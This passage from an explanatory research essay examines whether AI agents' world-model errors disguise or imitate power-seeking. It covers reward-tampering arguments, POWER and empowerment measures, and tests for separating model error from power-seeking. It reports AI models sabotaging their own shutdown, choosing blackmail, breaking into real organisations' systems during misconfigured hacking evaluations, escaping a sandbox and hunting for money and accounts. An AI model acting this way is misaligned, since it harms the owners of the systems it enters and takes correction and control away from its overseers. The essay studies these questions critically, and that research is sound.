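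Xu and colleagues tested their predictions on six families of language models. The models made repeated choices and were shown the results of their last ten, but their weights didn't change. In the flattery experiment, models settled reliably on honesty only when honest answers earned approval more than half the time and flattering answers less than half. In the deception experiment, system prompts gave the models different expectations about detection. Models with an optimistic prompt deceived nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain, while models with a pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk.

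These results match the theory, but a prompt may work as an instruction about how to behave rather than a limit on what the model can learn. The experiments concern sycophancy and deception, and don't test whether a false belief about shutdown or control would last in the same way.

### Interventions that nobody has tried

An agent can retain untested errors even when it can represent the truth and correctly predicts everything it experiences. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe an idealised agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that should have no reason to seek power in the outside world. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its messages and types in its rewards. It seeks to maximise only the current episode's rewards, and the episode ends before the door opens, so any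 influence it gained outside would come too late to raise them.

BoMAI considers an enormous range of possible world models, picks the most probable one and plans with it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from watching. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI will eventually predict accurately what follows from both its own actions and the mentor's, and earn at least as much reward as the mentor would.

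These results don't rule out a dangerous mistake. BoMAI's reward is the number the operator types in one model, and the number stored in the computer's memory in another. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit all of BoMAI's experience perfectly. But under the second, BoMAI might gain by tricking the operator into starting some process outside the room that later alters the memory.

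BoMAI could discover the mistake by trying the plan, but its designers want to prevent exactly that attempt. In the terms used here, the attempt would be imitation, since a correct model would give BoMAI no reason to intervene. A false option of this kind can also remain untested for a long time, because a planner that can't yet find a way to trick the operator gets no evidence about whether the trick would increase its reward.

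Cohen and colleagues therefore rely on BoMAI's prior, the weight it gives each model before seeing any data. They limit the memory a model can use to compute during an episode, and multiply its weight by a number β below 1 for each memory cell it needs. With β = 0.01, a model that needs three extra cells starts with a millionth of the weight. A model that predicts outside events will affect the current rewards has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take more memory. A model that treats the outside world as unchanging until the episode ends can do that computation afterward.

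"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" proves that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't harmless needs more memory than the true one. The paper supports this assumption only indirectly, by observing that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better-performing agents on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard. The guarantee covers only the long run, and nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world.

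### What a reward signal is evidence of

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) make a broader argument about agents that must work out their goal from the rewards they receive. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this conclusion, and that the agent therefore has an incentive to take over the process that supplies its rewards.

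Suppose the caretaker counts clean cups and types the total into a terminal, which sends it to the cup robot as a reward. The robot could learn that clean cups produce reward, or that numbers typed into the terminal do. Both models make the same predictions as long as the caretaker counts correctly. If the robot typed in a number itself, it would receive that number as reward, which would support the second model.

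The terminal model is right about what the robot will receive and wrong only about what the caretaker wanted, so more learning would strengthen it. If the robot's objective is to maximise the rewards it receives, it has a reason to guard the terminal from the caretaker. This would be real power-seeking rather than an imitation of it, because a robot with the same objective and a perfect model would also guard the terminal.

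The argument depends on several assumptions that critics can reject. One is that the agent has enough freedom of action to intervene. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, acknowledges that this assumption fails for simple systems with restricted actions but says that internet access would be enough for it to hold for an advanced agent. Another assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat people in any winnable contest over the reward. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter argue that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion requires the agent to succeed, which is a much stronger claim than that it has an incentive to try.

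Another objection is that trained agents may not try to maximise reward. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses this objection, and Turner argues for it. It again applies less to a planner that searches directly for the highest predicted reward. If the designers instead write a reward function that counts cups in the planner's predicted states, the planner doesn't have to infer its goal from a signal, so it avoids the ambiguity in that inference.

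The argument also shows only that both models fit the data. An agent could still favour the intended model if its prior gave that model more weight, much as BoMAI's prior favours models with a frozen outside world. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including short-sighted agents and agents that imitate people, and raise concerns about each.

### What a corrected model would expose

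Better models don't always lead to more power-seeking. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), a later version of the BoMAI paper, contrasts BoMAI with AIXI, an earlier idealised agent designed by Hutter. Suppose AIXI's reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. AIXI will probably learn this, because it is true, and would then seize control of the key if it could. BoMAI eventually learns, also correctly, that nothing it does outside the room can change its current rewards, so it has no reason to seek control there. The two agents behave differently because of what their rewards depend on and how far ahead they plan.

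Correcting a model therefore exposes a power-seeking tendency only where power actually helps the agent achieve its goal. At the fork, removing false rooms beyond the bay would expose this tendency, but removing false rooms off the hall would make some robots stop avoiding the technician.

Ordinary learning works best on false options that the agent tries, survives and records, such as a grasp that misses or a room off the hall that isn't there. It works badly on options that the agent underrates and on predictions about what happens after shutdown. Errors in either tend to make an agent look more docile than it would be with a correct model. The untried intervention in BoMAI is an exception, because it could make an agent seek control that is useless to it.

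Long experience is therefore weak evidence that an agent's acceptance of shutdown will last. Engineers might add a few records of what happens in the loading bay after the technician switches off a robot, perhaps to make the model more complete. Many robots that had always walked into the bay would then avoid the technician, even though no reward function had changed.

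## Power-seeking measured in trained and deployed systems

No published study appears to measure both model exploitation and power-seeking in the same planner. Researchers have calculated POWER in small mazes, but they gave the agents an exact model of the maze. They have also tested whether language models resist shutdown or take control of things they shouldn't, but nobody can separate a language model's predictions from its choices.

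### POWER in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, calculated POWER, the average best return over many reward functions, for agents in a maze with 31 open cells. They drew rewards at random between 0 and 1 and used the maze's exact rules to find the best policy for each set of rewards. For an agent that cares almost only about its next step, POWER was highest at junctions. For a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), it was highest in a few central cells, from which no part of the maze is far away.

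They then added a second agent. One agent represents a human, who learns the best policy for each reward function while the other agent moves at random. The other represents an AI that learns much faster, so it gets to optimise against the human's finished policies, and the human can't respond. The two agents' rewards are unrelated. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions and found negative correlations:

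| Discount factor γ | Agents can pass through each other | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Positions that were good for one agent therefore tended to be bad for the other, although neither had any interest in harming the other. For example, with γ = 0.1 and no blocking, the human's POWER in one cell was 0.680 when the AI stood in a nearby corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction.

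Blocking had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents. When short-sighted agents stood next to each other, both lost POWER, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI could use blocking to trap the human. Its POWER was highest when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was two steps from sealing the exit. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

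Conflict is more likely in this set-up because the human can't adapt to the AI and each agent's reward depends on both agents' positions. The AI therefore changes the human's rewards whenever it moves, even if the two never touch. The results come from a few small grids and are examples of what can happen.

*The Veto Variable* cites POWERplay, the software that Harris released for these experiments, as evidence that researchers have measured power-seeking at this scale. But the software measures how useful a position is on average over many goals. An agent with one particular goal may have no reason to move to that position, as with the detour in Turner and colleagues' counterexample.

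All the agents in these experiments planned with the exact rules, but the two versions of the maze show how one wrong rule could change an AI's behavior. Suppose the agents block each other, but the AI learned its model from a log in which they never met. Its model might then let them pass through each other, and the AI would see no advantage in waiting near the dead end. Correcting the model would reveal that advantage, so the error disguises a power-seeking tendency. If the agents could instead pass through each other but the model said they couldn't, the AI might guard a corridor that the human was free to leave, and the error would imitate power-seeking.

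### Empowerment from a learned model

Some researchers use a different measure, *empowerment*, which doesn't involve rewards. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's choice of actions can carry about the state it ends up in. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in the time allowed. An agent whose objective is empowerment seeks control directly.

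At the fork with six false rooms beyond the loading bay, the right side has three outcomes and an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits. The left side actually has one outcome and an empowerment of 0, but in the model it has seven outcomes and 2.8 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment in this model would go left into the bay and lose all control over its outcome.

Ordinary sampling error can also inflate the estimate. Suppose a robot has four buttons, each of which lights a red or a green lamp at random, so the robot has no control over the colour. If it has pressed each button once and estimates the probabilities by counting, its model predicts that every button will always give the colour it gave the first time. In 7 cases out of 8, the four presses include both colours, so under this model the robot can choose between red and green. Its control is then estimated at one bit, when the true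 figure is zero.

The same bias exists in general because empowerment is a convex function of the transition probabilities. If the estimated probabilities are right on average, the empowerment calculated from them is too high on average or, at best, correct. More data reduces the bias. An agent that seeks empowerment would tend to press the buttons again and find out that they don't work, but it couldn't test options it expects to have after shutdown.

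These results follow from the definition. No published experiment seems to have trained an agent to maximise empowerment or option value in a learned model and then measured how much the model's errors inflated the estimate.

### Shutdown and blackmail tests on language models

Most language-model agents have no separate planner and world model. A single network predicts the effects of possible actions, evaluates them and chooses one, so researchers can't replace its predictions alone. The agents described in *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) are an exception. They use a second, text-based model to check commands before running them, and the paper shows how a wrong prediction could let through a script that deletes system files.

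*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong conceptual arguments for power-seeking but no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power. The closest evidence came from early experiments in which larger language models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more likely to express a desire to gain power or avoid shutdown.

More recent tests measure actions. According to *Power-Seeking AI*, an online research report, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79% of runs without an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, and in 7% of runs with one. The drop may mean that o3 was mostly trying to finish its task and hadn't understood that shutdown took priority. Or o3 may have treated shutdown as something to avoid, and the instruction changed its goal enough to outweigh that. The sabotage that continued despite the instruction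 is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, though it may still be one.

*Power-Seeking AI* contrasts the 79% with 0% for models that Anthropic trained with "Constitutional AI", and suggests that training methods may matter more than capability. The comparison can't show that training matters more, because the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways. Anthropic also trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning, so the contrast isn't simply between models trained with and without it.

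80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025) describes a study by Anthropic in which leading models could either fail at a task or succeed by doing something harmful, such as blackmail. They consistently chose the harmful action, which shows that they would use leverage over people to succeed. The researchers built the scenarios around that choice, so the study doesn't show how often models would look for leverage when they had other ways to succeed.

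A model may also suspect that such a scenario is fictional, which would make its behaviour weaker evidence of what it would do to real people. In 2026, by contrast, several models were told that a test was simulated when it wasn't.

### Real break-ins during simulated exercises

Several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and they did have it.

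In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. In September, after a closer study, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which reported a fourth incident and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

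The clearest evidence of biased reasoning comes from Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package on a public site. In its written reasoning, the model clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When investigators showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems.

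Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly but usually didn't while pursuing its task, so more training data about real websites might not have helped. The cup robot's false reward of 6, by contrast, came from a lack of data.

The investigators also edited the transcripts and reran the models from chosen points, which is the nearest anyone has come to correcting a language model's beliefs and repeating the experiment:

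| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Cues that the target was real | At one decision, statements that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | An unambiguous statement that the target was real | The model never continued by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative |
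| Internal research model | Reasoning that began by stating that the environment was real | The model backed off in 100% of reruns, up from 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | Actions against the target stayed at about two thirds of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Actions against the target fell from about 69% to 23% |

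A false belief explains only part of Mythos 5's behaviour. An unambiguous statement stopped the original attack, so the belief mattered, but strong cues changed what the model wrote without changing what it did. Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part.

Anthropic also found that the models' earlier actions affected their later ones. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. A planner that searches from scratch at every step doesn't have this tendency to continue what it has started.

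### Whether the models were seeking power

Mythos 5 tried to acquire resources. It needed an email account to publish the package and a phone number to open the account, so it looked for money to buy a number. When it found a free email service, it used that instead. The September assessment found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the incidents, no coordination between copies of a model, and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

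Some of the models also tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to quit the exercise, but the quit command failed because of another configuration mistake. It tried to quit seven more times before the session ended, and broke into other systems in the meantime. When the investigators gave the internal research model a working way to quit, it always did so within four turns of learning that its target had gone down. An agent with a strong general tendency to keep its options open would have had reason to carry on.

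The incidents show that a model can gain real access to other people's systems while holding a false belief about its environment. They don't show that any model wanted access for its own sake, and the power-seeking theorems don't predict this, since the theorems concern power as a means to other goals. The incidents are also weak evidence about power as a means, because the assigned task was to break into something. To find a general tendency, researchers would have to test whether models seek access across tasks with many different goals.

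Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, although a model would have had far less opportunity in most of those runs. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluator, access to the transcripts for a separate investigation.

The unauthorised actions in 2026 did not all follow from the same mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about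 700 agents took part in the attack and concluded that they were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This resembles power-seeking more than the Claude incidents do, because the agents gained access to one system to do better at something else. But they sought that access for one narrow purpose, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, which makes the agents' motives harder to reconstruct.

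### Four tests to separate model error from power-seeking

Researchers could compare a planner's predicted return with the return it gets. They could also correct its model and repeat the experiment, swap the rewards of different outcomes to see whether its choice changes, or calculate POWER in both the model and the environment. The table applies all four tests to the robot at the fork, where the left door leads to the bay and the right door to the hall. Each pair of returns or POWER values lists the model's figure first and the real one second.

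| Error in the model | Return | Switched off, before and after correction | Can swapping rewards change the door? | POWER on the left | POWER on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80, 0.80 | 25%, 25% | Yes | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Six false rooms beyond the bay | 0.91, 0.64 | 70%, 25% | Yes | 0.88, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Six false rooms off the hall | 0.91, 0.64 | 10%, 25% | Yes | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.75 |
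| False passage from the bay to the real rooms | 0.80, 0.50 | 100%, 25% | No | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Two real rooms missing | 0.67, 0.67 | 50%, 25% | Yes | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.75 |
| Reward for "off" overrated by 1 | 1.50, 0.50 | 100%, 25% | No | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.75 |

Comparing returns is the easiest test, but it doesn't detect the two missing rooms and gives the same figures for false rooms on either side. It also easily misses rare events. If a model is wrong about something that happens once in a thousand runs, a hundred runs have a 90% chance of not including it. A gap between the two returns can also have causes other than exploitation. In the hazard experiments with the simulated robot, most of the gap came from a deliberately optimistic value estimate.

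Correcting the agent's world model is the most direct test, because displacement, disguise and imitation are all defined by what the agent would do with a correct model. Researchers can realistically obtain a correct model in a simulator, but rarely elsewhere. A partial correction can be misleading. Suppose the model contains three false rooms beyond the bay and three adjoining the hall, so that 40% of robots end up switched off. Removing only the three adjoining the hall raises the share to 57%, although removing all six would lower it to 25%. Researchers also have to restart the agent from a point before it did anything irreversible. The reruns of Claude's transcripts could do this only partly, because each still contained Claude's earlier actions.

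Swapping rewards shows whether an agent is pursuing outcomes or is stuck on one action, but only if the swap includes shutdown. Suppose researchers exchange only the rewards of the three rooms. A robot with an exact model that prefers a room to "off" keeps choosing the right door, because all three rooms are behind it, and so does a robot whose reward predictor greatly overrates one of the rooms. If researchers instead exchange the rewards of "off" and the best room, the first robot switches to the left door and the second doesn't. Researchers also need to record the planned destination, because the false passage sends every robot through the left door whatever its rewards are, even though the robots plan to reach different places.

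With language models, changing the assigned task is a rough substitute for swapping rewards. Anthropic did something similar by giving models ordinary software and data-engineering tasks in a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get past the sandbox's boundary in 59% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. Mythos 5 therefore behaves this way outside hacking exercises too. However, the researchers designed the tasks so that no model could complete them without probing or crossing the boundary. Adding tasks that models could finish inside the sandbox would show whether they seek access when they don't need it.

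Of the four tests, only calculating POWER twice measures how far the model misjudges the agent's options on each side of the fork. It misses errors in the reward predictor and doesn't show which option the agent will choose. The result also depends on which states the reward functions treat as different, as Dreamland illustrates. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as well. Two agents in a maze with 31 cells have 961 combinations of positions, and three have 29,791. Nobody could list the states for a language model working on the internet.

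All four tests would be practical in one of the small POWERplay mazes if researchers added a shutdown cell and gave the planner a learned model instead of the exact rules.
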